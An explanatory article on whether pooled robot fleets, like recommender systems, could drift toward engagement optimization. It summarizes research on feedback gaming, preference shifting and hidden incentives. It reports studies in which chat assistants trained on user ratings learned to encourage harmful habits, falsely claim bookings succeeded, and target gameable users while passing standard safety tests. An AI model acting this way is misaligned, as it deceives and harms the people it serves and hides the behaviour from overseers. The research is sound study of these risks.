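# Fleet learning across deployed robots and the question of engagement optimization

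## How robot fleets and recommender systems learn from use

In fleet learning, engineers train one shared policy on the pooled experience of many deployed robots and send the update back to all of them. A policy is the learned program that maps what a robot senses to what it does. A fleet of household robots works in thousands of kitchens, so when a fault turns up in a few homes, engineers can correct it in every robot. Recommender systems, which pick the videos, posts or films a person sees next, have learned from their users in a similar loop for years. Critics often accuse them of drifting towards whatever exploits people's weaknesses.

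It is an open question whether robot fleets will drift the same way as recommender systems. A policy trained on reactions from thousands of homes may learn both how to handle dishes and how to get favorable reactions from their owners. The basic training procedure does not separate the two. Much depends on what the designers count as a good result, and most of the disagreement is about that choice.

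### Policies, imitation and reward

Today's robot policies take in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a plain-language instruction, and output a short sequence of movements. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026), a paper on robots that pool their work, writes such a policy as π_θ(A_t | o_t, g), the probability of the action sequence A_t given the observation o_t and the instruction g. θ stands for the policy's parameters, the numbers in its neural network that training adjusts.

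Imitation learning changes θ so that the policy reproduces recorded actions. The recordings may show a person steering the robot through a task, or they may come from an intervention, in which a person corrects or takes over from a robot or car while it is acting. In a variant called filtered imitation, engineers train the policy to copy only those of its own past episodes that received a good mark.

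In reinforcement learning, designers assign a number, called a reward, to the results of a policy's actions, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. The reward can be very sparse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, give a reward of 1 only when an episode ends in success and 0 at every other moment, so a robot that spends four minutes making tea receives no reward until the end, and then only if it succeeds. To link that reward to the earlier movements, they train a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come after a given action in a given situation. The critic can then assign a lower value to a poor grasp in the first minute that causes a spill in the fourth.

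*Learning while Deploying* (2026), robot maker AGIBOT's plain-language account of the same system, points out that reinforcement learning can use failed attempts, partial progress and recoveries, which filtering for good behaviour throws away.

### The fleet loop in five steps

AGIBOT gives the example of a kitchen robot that makes tea in the morning and cocktails at night, in a house where the counter is a little higher than in the laboratory and the shaker is transparent. Laboratory training alone will not prepare a robot for every such house. The fleet loop is meant to close this gap.

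1. Deploy: the company installs the current shared policy on every robot.
2. Record: each robot logs what it sensed and what it did until the task succeeds, fails or runs out of time. One such run is an episode, written τ. If a person intervenes, the log keeps the person's corrective action.
3. Label: someone or something marks the episode as good or bad. This mark is the outcome label, written y.
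4. Update: a central computer gathers the labelled episodes from all the robots, often mixes them with older data, and adjusts θ.
5. Redeploy: the company sends the new version to the whole fleet, and the robots begin to record again.

The rest of the loop depends on the labelling step. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, human operators supply the labels. Each episode stays at the robot's site until an operator has judged it, and then the record goes to the training computers. Successful episodes provide actions to copy. For failures, the software searches successful episodes from any robot for moments similar to those before the failure, and trains on these matches more often.

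Wang and colleagues update the policy by reinforcement learning. Their target for the new policy is proportional to π_β(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where π_β(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s under a fixed reference policy that came from human demonstrations. The exponential factor grows with the critic's estimate Q, so the new policy favours actions the critic scores highly. Engineers choose the constant λ, which partly determines how far a fleet could move from its demonstrations towards those actions. A larger λ keeps the robots closer to what people demonstrated.

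### The same steps in a feed

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender as a policy, in terms a roboticist would recognize. The policy's observation is the history of what it has shown a person and what the person chose, and its action is a slate, the next list of items.

A company with a recommender system deploys a ranking model to all its users. The app records each list of recommendations it shows and how the user responds, and clicks or watch time become the training label. Engineers update the model on the pooled records and redeploy it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a study of chat assistants, that repeated deployment and retraining is a standard practice for recommender systems.

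Recommender systems get their labels differently, from users' ordinary behaviour. Someone who watches a video to the end is grading it, usually without thinking of it that way. In the documentation for the code of its "For You" feed, X (2026) lists fifteen reactions that its model predicts for every candidate post, including a like, a reply, a click, a pause to read, a block and a report. A post's score is the sum of the predicted probabilities, each multiplied by a weight: Σ weight_i × P(action_i). Likes and shares have positive weights, and blocks and reports have negative ones. The feed then shows the highest-scoring posts, after some filtering and an adjustment for variety among authors.

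Companies choose those weights and revise them. YouTube first relied on clicks, but it noticed that people often clicked on videos without watching them, so it added watch time in 2012. Later it concluded that viewers regret some of their watching, and it began asking them to rate videos from one to five stars. Time spent on a video that earns four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Few people answer surveys, so the company trained a model to predict everyone else's answers. Each time, engineers changed what counted as a good outcome but kept the same loop.

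Both industries describe the loop they hope for as a flywheel. Wang and colleagues describe a data flywheel in which deploying more robots improves the shared policy, which improves all later deployment. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026), a paper on recommenders at Netflix, describes a flywheel in which better measurement leads to better items and decisions, these attract more users, and the users' signals further improve the measurement.

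| | Robot fleet | Recommender system |
|---|---|---|
| What they share | Pooled records train one policy, which goes back to every robot | Pooled records train one policy, which goes back to every user's feed |
| Action space | Movements of arms and grippers | A choice of items from a catalogue |
| Cost of an error | A spill, a broken object or an injury; often a person must reset the scene | Usually a skipped item; the harm, if any, builds up over many choices |
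| Who labels | Today mostly operators; in principle also sensors or customers | The users, mostly through what they do |
| Interactions a day | 9,834 episodes in a one-day run by 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, with 45 to 222 per robot | More than 80 billion signals, according to YouTube |

The last row compares unlike things. A robot episode lasts minutes and contains thousands of recorded moments, while a signal may be a single click. But each episode yields only one label, so the 96 robots produced fewer than ten thousand judgements in a working day. A fleet of that size mostly cannot test the very slight differences in what people respond to that a feed can, though fleets may grow. The row on action space is not settled either, because a household robot that speaks, or that chooses when to approach someone, can affect people in ways that a pair of arms folding shirts cannot.

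### What the loop maximizes

*Learning from Fleet Experience* states the aim of fleet learning in one line:

J(θ) = E[y(τ)]

Here τ is an episode a robot produces by running the policy with parameters θ, and y(τ) is its outcome label, 1 for good and 0 for bad. E is the expected value, or average, over all the episodes the policy might produce. J(θ) is thus the expected share of episodes labeled good, and training adjusts θ to maximize this share. If y is instead the number of minutes watched, the same formula describes a recommender, with J as average watch time.

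Filtered imitation also optimizes J, for small steps, even though it only copies episodes with good labels. Let y be an episode's label (1 for good, 0 for bad), J the expected value of y, and p_θ(τ) the probability of episode τ under the policy. By a standard identity, the direction in which J rises fastest is ∇J = E[y(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ)]. Bad episodes add nothing to this average because their label is 0, so ∇J equals J times the average of ∇log p_θ(τ) over the good episodes. That average is the direction in which a policy moves when it imitates its good episodes. *Learning from Fleet Experience* proves a version of this result, on the condition that the episodes come from the current policy and that some of them succeed.

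So the choice of algorithm matters less to the dispute than the source of y. In practice, y may come from an operator who judges the episode, a sensor, a customer's rating, or a customer's behaviour, such as renewing a subscription or switching the robot off. In a supervised car, which steers and brakes itself while a human driver must watch and be ready to take over, y can also come from the driver's interventions.

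The source of y can change which behaviour training favours. Suppose a fleet has learned two ways of washing up. The careful way leaves every plate clean in 90 homes out of 100, and 90 customers approve. The quick way leaves every plate clean in only 80 homes, but the robot stacks the cleanest plates in front, and 93 customers approve. If y comes from customers' ratings, J is 0.90 for the careful way and 0.93 for the quick way, so training favours the quick way, even though nobody programmed the robots to deceive anyone. If y comes from an inspector who looks at every plate, J is 0.90 for the careful way and 0.80 for the quick way, so training favours the careful way.

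### Engagement, influence and harm

Engagement is observable use of a product, such as clicks, time spent, replies, return visits, and renewed subscriptions. Engagement optimization means training or selecting a system so that engagement rises, whether or not its users are better off. For example, a company that tries two robot policies and keeps the one with more renewals has optimized for engagement, even if an inspector provided the labels used to train each policy.

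Feedback gaming is narrower and means earning good outcome labels by influencing the person who gives them instead of doing the job better. The robot that stacks clean plates in front is a mild example. Williams and colleagues use the term for manipulation and deception by chat assistants, and they call a user gameable if harmful behavior can get good feedback from that person. Gaming is easier when people can't see all of the work. A customer who rates a kitchen as clean, for example, has probably not looked behind the bin. A policy can also condition on the person, which means acting differently depending on what it observes about the individual or household. It could then wash up more quickly and less carefully in homes where nobody checks.

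Arguments about engagement optimization often confuse influence, incentive and harm. Influence is the most common of the three and gives the least reason for criticism. Carroll and colleagues observe that any recommender has some effect on what its users like, so whoever chooses a recommender also chooses, knowingly or not, how to affect people. Similarly, people who own a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on cables learn to pick up cables, though no one trained the robot to change their behavior.

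A system has an incentive to change a person when doing so would raise its objective, J. This incentive comes from the objective and the setting, and doesn't imply that the machine wants anything. Carroll and colleagues locate it mainly in recommenders trained for long-term engagement, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, and a user who acquires an easily satisfied taste will click more for months. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click lacks that incentive but can still shift people's tastes as a side effect. Conversely, an incentive may have no effect if the policy has no action that would exploit it, or never finds one in training.

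Deciding whether a system has harmed someone requires a judgement about that person's interests, which neither J nor an engagement figure contains. Carroll and colleagues point out that if a system completely overwrote someone's preferences and the person stayed engaged, the system would score well on the usual metrics. But people change their tastes all the time, often gladly, and such a change is not in itself harmful. A system can also cause harm without any incentive to do so, as when a robot drops a knife.

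The mathematics of robot learning can obscure a policy's effect on people. For its proofs, *Learning from Fleet Experience* assumes that the dynamics of the environment do not depend on the policy's parameters, so the same movement in the same situation has the same effects whichever version of the policy made it. This assumption is sensible for a cardboard box but shakier for a householder whose expectations have changed because of last month's version, unless the description of the situation includes that history. Carroll and colleagues include this history by giving each user an internal state that changes after every slate of recommendations.

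People disagree about whether robot fleets will come to optimize for engagement. Some argue that a pooled fleet will, because customers' reactions will eventually supply the training label y and the shared policy will learn whatever earns good reactions. Others argue that robot fleets optimize physical tasks, with labels that record outcomes such as whether a shirt is folded, so training does not push them to influence people. Still others think pooling protects people better than learning separately in each home, since a policy trained across thousands of households can adapt less to the weaknesses of any one.

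## The case that a pooled fleet becomes an engagement optimizer

A robot fleet could end up optimizing for engagement without anyone intending it. The argument for this view is short:

1. The outcome label depends on a person, such as a customer who rates the robot or decides whether to keep paying for it.
2. The robot's behaviour can change that person's mood, habits, expectations or beliefs about what the robot did.
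3. The loop is closed, so labels from deployment train the next shared policy, which the company sends back to the same people.
4. The updates therefore favour behaviour that changes people in ways that improve their labels, as well as behaviour that does the job better.

Any fleet that learns from deployment has a closed loop and some influence on the people around its robots, though the extent of that influence depends on the product. The company decides whether the label depends on a customer. Some fleets already learn from people. *Learning from Fleet Experience* describes two earlier systems, including that of Wang and colleagues, in which human interventions feed into the shared updates. But taking the controls to stop a spill is a different kind of judgment from feeling pleased or annoyed at the end of the day.

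Paid operators are harder to game than customers. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. But a robot's cameras can see the customer, so its model could learn tricks that work on that customer in particular.

The argument's premises also leave out that training can favour a behaviour only if the policy sometimes produces it and the labels reflect the difference. Suppose a folding robot sometimes ends a job by turning towards its owner and waiting, and sometimes rolls away. It folds the shirts equally well either way. Customers approve 94% of the jobs that end with the turn and 90% of the others, and engineers train each new version to copy the approved jobs. If the copying is exact, each round multiplies the odds of the turn by 94/90, or about 1.044. If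 the turn starts in half of all jobs, it appears in about 90% of them after 50 rounds. If it starts in 1% of jobs, it takes about 106 rounds to reach half.

Turning towards the owner is harmless, and many people would like it. But the arithmetic would be the same if the robots earned the extra approvals by putting creased shirts at the bottom of the pile.

### Changing the inputs instead of doing the job

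Machine learning usually assumes that the data a system receives do not depend on what the system does. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines what happens when that assumption is false. One example is a news recommender whose designers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by making better predictions, but also by changing its users until they are easier to predict, for instance by driving away readers with moderate views.

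Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes. It is not always bad. For example, a collision alarm that works changes its own data by preventing collisions.

Krueger and colleagues also distinguish hidden incentives from revealed ones. An incentive is hidden if the training method would not lead the learner to the rewarded behaviour, even with unlimited capacity and experience, and revealed if it would. Short-horizon training, such as optimizing only for the next click, is one way to hide an incentive.

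They built two very small tests to see when such an incentive stays hidden. One is a prediction task in which a deliberately wrong guess makes later targets easier to predict. The other is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but loses a full point in the next, so a learner that always defects averages −1/2 a round and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers trained the learners on the current round's reward alone, so the learners should defect, and with ordinary training they did.

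Then the researchers added an outer loop that ran many learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. They did not change the reward, and each learner still trained on the current reward alone. With large populations, the learners now often cooperated. Cooperating improved a learner's position in later rounds, so learners that happened to cooperate scored well and the outer loop copied them.

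A robot company runs an outer loop of this kind whenever it tries several releases and keeps one. Suppose it trains two releases of a laundry robot on inspectors' labels alone and puts each in 5,000 homes for three months. Release A handles 92% of loads correctly and Release B handles 91%. Release B also happens to put clothes where owners cannot find them without asking the robot. 81% of homes renew with A and 84% with B, so the company keeps B and trains the next release from it. The company has selected a robot that makes its owners more dependent, even though renewals were never in the training data.

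Judging the releases over a shorter period would not necessarily help. In the prisoner's dilemma test, cooperation appeared even when the outer loop selected after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, and so already benefits from the conditions it created. Similarly, if the laundry company compared only the last week's ratings, release B would still benefit from its effect on owners over the previous eleven weeks. Q-learning, a common learning method, sometimes failed the test even without an outer loop. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, apparently because it picked up the same correlation.

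How far this applies to robots depends on how much selection a company does. In these tests, larger populations and more frequent selection made failures more likely. A website's operator can constantly compare many versions, while a company that ships hardware may compare only a handful of releases a year, and its staff can ask why one of them did well. With so few candidates, there may never be a release that games its owners.

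Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article always increases interest in its topic, and each type of reader comes back more or less often depending on how much they like the top article. They compared recommenders with and without an outer loop that selected among 20 of them every ten steps. Selection raised accuracy faster, but it also moved readers' interests faster and further and changed the mix of readers more quickly. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so they showed only that selection made it worse, and only for recommenders with accuracy above 60%. At low accuracy, selection was associated with less drift. If robots are similar, a fleet that still makes frequent mistakes might look safe in this respect but become unsafe as it improves.

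One remedy, called context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so any later benefit from its actions in one copy goes to the next learner there. This mostly worked in the two small tests but not in the news simulation. A robot company could rotate candidate releases among homes in the same way, but on this evidence it should not count on that working.

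### Tastes that are easier to satisfy

The laundry example assumes that a change in the owner pays off later. Carroll and colleagues built a simulation in which they could measure such a payoff. They represent a user's tastes at time t as a vector u_t and the item the user chooses as a vector x_t. Engagement is the product u_tᵀx_t, which is large when the item points in the same direction as the tastes. The chance that a user picks item x from a slate is proportional to

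P(x in the slate) · exp(β xᵀu_t)

where β sets how consistently the user picks what they like. At β = 0 the choice ignores taste altogether.

After each slate, the simulated user predicts what future slates will contain and shifts towards tastes that those slates would satisfy, while still giving some weight to their current tastes. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic model in which people partly choose their own preferences. They represented tastes as directions on a circle and started all users near 130 degrees. They also made β depend on the direction, so that users with certain tastes choose more consistently. A recommender can get more engagement from those users, so it can increase engagement by shifting others towards the same tastes.

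The researchers then trained a myopic recommender, which optimizes only the next choice, and a long-horizon one, which uses reinforcement learning to optimize engagement over the whole interaction. They scored the items that users chose in three ways, averaging over 1,000 simulated users:

| Engagement measured against | Myopic | Long-horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at that moment | 5.71 | 7.49 |
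| The user's original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| The tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon recommender is clearly better by the usual measure, in the first row. But its items were worth about nothing when judged by the tastes people started with. It gained engagement by moving people to a different part of the circle. The myopic recommender pushed tastes in the same direction, but less. Carroll and colleagues also use such comparisons as a penalty during training.

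A longer horizon strengthens the incentive to change users because the loss comes once and the gain recurs. Suppose an unwelcome slate loses 0.5 points of engagement today but shifts the user's tastes so that every later slate gets 0.1 points more. Over a horizon of H slates, the shift increases total engagement if 0.1 × (H − 1) is greater than 0.5. A recommender that optimizes over one slate would never show the unwelcome slate, while one that optimizes over ten would show it, losing 0.5 points and gaining 0.9.

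Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on this incentive, and that not every real setting will be like this. Their experiment is good evidence of what happens when easily satisfied tastes exist and a recommender can steer people to them, but not of how often those conditions hold. A related simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh has the same limit. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, describes how a simple Q-learning recommender learned to polarize its users in a simulation where seeing opposing political views makes people more extreme. Sparr's own recommenders add little on this point because he deliberately rewarded some of them for manipulation.

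Robot training rewards behavior over a short horizon. The tea-making robot of Wang and colleagues gets its reward after about four minutes, so its training can't directly credit a change in the owner that takes weeks. A company that chooses releases by customer renewals has a horizon of months. For robots, the argument from long horizons therefore applies much better to how a company chooses among releases than to how it trains each one.

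### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams and colleagues came closer to testing the whole argument, though with chat assistants. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained language model that behaved well almost everywhere at first. It talked with users simulated by a second language model, which also rated its replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. Training made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. The researchers repeated the process with each new version until ratings stopped rising, then examined the highest-rated version, since a developer would probably choose that one.

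Early experiments used filtered imitation, in which the model copies only the best-rated conversations. Training was slower and less reliable, but the results were similar, so the effect does not depend on one particular algorithm.

There were four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings in all:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
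| Therapy talk | Approval of a harmful habit, such as gambling or drinking | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | Keeping quiet about an error in the booking tool | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | A risky choice that the user then enjoyed | To leave out the risks, so that more users made the choice |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

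The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about selling medicines taken from work to pay for tickets. The assistant called this a temporary loan. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained models from another family, Gemma-2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

In those runs every simulated user gave gameable ratings. This is especially unrealistic for therapy talk, since many people who ask for help with a drinking problem would rate honest advice highly. The researchers therefore mixed gameable users with others in that setting, and only the gameable ones rewarded harmful encouragement. They described the gameable users to the assistant as gullible or overdependent on it, and the others as independent. Even when just 2% of the users were gameable, the assistant learned to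 encourage harm with them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. A small group can have this effect because a policy that distinguishes between the groups loses no reward from the majority.

The assistant learned to target gameable users even without the word "gullible" to identify them. The researchers removed the word in follow-up runs where half the users were gameable. When the profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the assistant learned the harmful behaviour faster than before, perhaps because the original description had prompted it to take extra care. When the openings were identical and the assistant could tell users apart only by their replies, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with the others. A household robot would have many more cues, since it can see who lives alone and who checks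 its work.

Two obvious safeguards did not fix the problem. Mixing ordinary safety training into every round barely reduced the harm in therapy talk, even when safety examples made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Using a different language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In therapy talk and political questions, the assistant could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to catch.

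Standard tests mostly missed this behaviour. Scores on published tests for flattery and toxic language often did not change after training, even when all users had been gameable. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's. This is not surprising, because general tests contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour. Worse, added safety training improved the scores without removing the harm in therapy conversations. Another language model could recognize blatant harm but could not reliably recognize subtle harm, and only a developer with access to the training conversations could run such a check properly.

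The researchers also let a trained assistant write out its reasoning before it replied, and it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of intent. But a developer who checked the reasoning for warning signs might well be reassured.

These experiments have serious limits. The users were simulated, the models were small by current standards, and everything happened in text. Some of the settings were artificial, such as a booking tool that always failed. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that the behaviour can emerge, not how common it is, and that a small minority of gameable users is enough. That reply is fair as far as the 2% result goes, but they ran that experiment only for therapy talk. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps and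 found no significant increase in harm over one or two steps, which they blame on unstable training. The evidence linking long horizons to manipulation therefore comes from the recommender simulations.

No one seems to have replicated the 2% experiment or directly challenged it. The closest later result uses reactions from real people and is much milder. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an assistant trained partly to attract "Love Reactions" from users. Many messages that had earned the reaction were affectionate goodbyes, and the assistant began to say goodbye too often. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with a moderate weight on the reaction and to 2.8% with an aggressive one, where the assistant sometimes repeated the word many times. Other training objectives largely preserved safety and helpfulness, and adjusting the weights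 kept the problem small. This is a silly form of feedback gaming that anyone reading the replies would notice.

Flattery is a more worrying case. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted flattering models more, which gives developers little reason to curb the flattery. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimized for well-being, describes flattery as a predictable result of training on approval and notes that OpenAI withdrew overly flattering updates.

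### What carries over to robots

Few authors make this argument about pooled robot fleets, so the case has to be assembled from work on recommenders and language models. Much of the writing on manipulation by robots is about tricks that come from a robot's design, whereas in the argument about fleets nobody designs the trick. Deceptive Patterns, a website about manipulative design, lists a paper which argues that designers could program manipulative tricks into social robots and exploit the feelings people have for them. Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues (2021) raise a similar danger with personalized robots for people with dementia.

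*ComBodied Agents* (2026) discusses AI agents that learn a person's routines, emotional states and vulnerabilities. It warns that if a company optimizes such an agent for engagement or retention, the agent may learn to increase the person's dependence. The paper expects this to be more serious than with ordinary apps because users may come to see the agent as a trusted companion. It presents this as a risk to plan for and does not report having observed it.

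The premise that robots can change people's behaviour in order to score well has better support. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes a standard method in which the robot has a reward and a model of how people react, and picks the actions that lead to the most reward. If the reward is higher when a human driver slows down, a self-driving car will merge in front of that driver. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) cites several earlier projects in which robots learned to influence people through offline reinforcement learning, which trains on stored records, as a fleet can. In all this work, however, the designers wanted the robot to influence people. It shows that robots can do so, but not whether a fleet would learn to do so without being designed to, while training on a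 task such as folding shirts.

It is also uncertain how much a body adds to a robot's influence. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) notes that robots were more persuasive than computers in some studies, and that people in a healthcare setting followed a robot's instructions more than a tablet's. But it also cites studies that found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its on-screen version, or between a robot and a smart speaker. The paper still concludes that a physical presence can amplify the effects of personalization, including the harmful ones. That seems plausible for a robot that lives with someone for years, although most of the comparisons in the paper concern how people perceive a robot rather than what it could get them to do.

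The premise that labels come from customers is the one most likely to change. In *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems*, Huang, Doğan and Gunes (2026) report that researchers already use reinforcement learning to adapt social robots to people's immediate reactions, such as gestures, facial expressions and speech. They want to add recommender techniques. Each robot would build a profile of its user from past interactions and use a ranking function to score every possible action for that user. They also suggest combining individual profiles into group and global ones. Their proposal includes safeguards for privacy, bias and fairness, and a score for user preference need not measure engagement. But if a company trained one shared policy on the immediate reactions of all its customers, every premise of the argument would hold for its fleet.

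## The case that robot fleets optimize tasks, not attention

In the published experiments with robot fleets, outcome labels mostly record what happened to an object, such as whether a towel was folded. On this view, if a robot charms its owner but drops plates, the label depends only on the plates, so training does not reward the next version for being more charming.

Few roboticists argue at length that fleets optimize tasks rather than attention, but many build this view into their objectives. *Learning from Fleet Experience* maximizes the probability that the robot completes its task, and Wang and colleagues reward only success. The argument that fleets will drift toward optimizing engagement depends on a training label that varies with the customer, and neither objective uses one.

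This view describes today's research fleets well. Whether it will also describe home robots depends on who labels their work and how much of that work the labeler can see.

### Collective Experience Learning

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, by researchers at Tsinghua University, AGIBOT and Infinigence AI, describes a method called Collective Experience Learning. The method is meant to remove a bottleneck in earlier fleet systems. When a policy learns from human corrections, somebody has to watch the robots and take over, so a larger fleet needs more supervisors.

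The researchers still began with expert demonstrations, which they used to train a policy for each of five tasks. These policies succeeded in 36.3% of trials on average. Operators then watched the robots work and took over when one made a mistake. The researchers trained the policies to imitate these corrections, which raised the average to 81.0%. People provided no demonstrations or corrections after that.

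The fleet then followed the usual loop, using filtered imitation. Each robot attempted the task alone, and an operator labelled the episode and reset the table. The policy learned to copy the pooled successes and was then sent back to the robots. Training used the failures only to find similar moments in those successes, and then copied those moments more often.

The search uses up to three seconds of observations, ending a third of a second before the recorded end of the failed episode. Software describes each moment by features of the robot's three camera images and its joint positions. It then finds the most similar stretch in each successful episode, which can be up to twice as long. It typically keeps the ten closest matches and adds a second before and after each. If one robot fumbles a charger, it can learn from another robot that held a charger in much the same position and placed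 it correctly.

Each short sequence of actions in the store has a priority w, and the chance that training uses it is proportional to w. After each search the software updates the priority:

w_new = 0.88 · w_old + (share of the sequence that lies inside a match)

A sequence that lies entirely within a match gains 1, and about 28% of that gain remains after ten more searches. Training therefore concentrates on the robots' recent mistakes.

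The researchers also use a simplified task with independent stages to explain why this should help. The robot succeeds only if it completes every stage, so its probability of success, J, is the product of (1 − φ_k) over all stages, where φ_k is the chance of failing at stage k. In this model, the benefit of copying a success from stage k is proportional to φ_k², so copying one from a stage the robot fails 20% of the time helps four times as much as copying one from a stage it fails 10% of the time.

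They tested the trained policies on two robots that had contributed no training data, with 60 trials per robot on each task and no human help:

| Task | Robots in training | Success before fleet learning | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers in a vase | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger and putting a phone in its place | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
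| Screwing a stool together | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone and its accessories | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The gain on flowers is one trial out of 120, but the other gains are substantial. The robots also did an average of 16.7 percentage points better than people who steered the same kind of robot by remote control. So the operators' skill did not limit what the fleet could learn from their labels.

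Larger fleets generally did better. With 16 robots, the policy for packing phones reached 86.7%, but with eight it ended up worse than it started. Each robot collected data for the same length of time regardless of fleet size, so larger fleets also had more data. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of many different robots from the benefit of more data.

Under the written rules for the test trials, a robot fails if it moves the vase by more than two centimetres, leaves the phone box slightly open, or makes no progress for eight seconds while packing the box. An operator who follows these rules has no reason to consider whether the robot seemed friendly.

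However, even a label about an object depends on someone's decision about what counts as doing the job. Under the rules, a robot that performs the steps in the wrong order fails even if the result is perfect. The rules for the T-shirt list five movements but set no standard for neatness. A customer would probably care about creases but not about which sleeve the robot folded first.

### Tea, cocktails and groceries

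Wang and colleagues trained one policy for eight tasks on 16 two-armed robots. Four robots restocked and tidied grocery shelves, freezers and coolers. The other twelve made tea, juice or cocktails, or packed shoes, with three robots assigned to each task. These four tasks usually took three to five minutes each.

Training began with 652.5 hours of stored records. Human demonstrations made up about half, and the rest came from earlier policies and from sessions in which a person explored ways to fail. About a third of the records were failures. The robots then worked for four hours, which added about 60 hours of experience across the fleet. The successes, failures and interventions from all eight tasks went into one shared buffer, and training drew about equally on old and new records.

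A critic that learns from such mixed records faces a difficulty. In the same situation, one robot's action may have led to success and another's to failure, and an average of the two hides the success. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a network to estimate the whole distribution of the values that the critic gives to recorded actions in a situation. To judge an action, they add its immediate reward to a quantile of the distribution for the situation that follows:

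target = r + γ^H · Quantile_τ(V(s′))

Here r is the reward during the current sequence of movements, s′ is the situation afterwards, V(s′) is the distribution of values there, H is the number of moments in the sequence, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The level τ, between 0 and 1, sets how optimistic the estimate is and can vary between situations.

Suppose the records contain ten actions for situation s′, and the critic assigns a value of 0.3 to seven of them and 0.9 to the other three. The average is 0.48. τ starts at 0.6 during training on stored records, which gives an estimate of 0.3, and at 0.9 during live training, which gives an estimate of 0.9. (The software lowers τ when the distribution is spread out, but not by enough to change the result here.) In live training, actions that make up less than a third of the records can therefore determine the estimate.

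This helps the fleet keep a rare but reliable way of recovering from a bad grasp. If customers supplied the labels, it would work equally well for keeping a rare but reliable way of pleasing them.

The final policy scored 95% on average across the eight tasks, compared with 76% for a policy trained only on demonstrations. This average mixes two measures. In the grocery tasks, each episode succeeded or failed, and the scores ranged from 97% to 100%. In the long tasks, trained evaluators gave each step 1 for a clean success, 0.5 for a small flaw or a single retry, and 0 for failure, so the 89% score for tea isn't the share of attempts the robots completed. The average for the long tasks was 68% with demonstrations alone, 79% after reinforcement learning on stored records and 91% after live training.

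The software gives a reward of 1 when an episode ends in success, but Wang and colleagues do not specify who or what judges success during live training. Operators decide when to intervene, but an intervention does not change the rule for rewarding the episode. Demonstrations always count as successes and deliberate exploration of failures never does, and none of these rules involves a customer.

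The objective also rewards speed. The robots act 30 times a second and γ is 0.9999, so a success after three minutes is worth about 0.58 at the start of the episode, and one after four minutes is worth about 0.49. The final policy finished the long tasks about 24 seconds sooner on average than the one trained on demonstrations. Many customers would welcome this, but a fleet that doesn't optimize for attention can still neglect other things people care about. Someone with a toddler in the kitchen might prefer a slower robot, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety.

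Neither study collected ratings from residents. Together they are good evidence that a fleet can learn difficult physical tasks from labels that don't depend on how anyone feels about the robot. They can't show what would happen if residents' feelings did affect the labels, which matters because Wang and colleagues expect fleets to learn from homes and shops as well as factories.

### Warehouses, offices and an earlier fleet in homes

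Warehouses have far larger fleets. In mid-2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 facilities. It also introduced DeepFleet, a set of AI models to coordinate the robots that carry shelves and packages around its warehouses. In Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*, Amazon's head of robotics compares DeepFleet to a traffic management system for a congested city.

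Amazon expected DeepFleet to improve the robots' travel efficiency by 10% (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). This is the company's own forecast for a new system, so it should carry less weight than a measured result.

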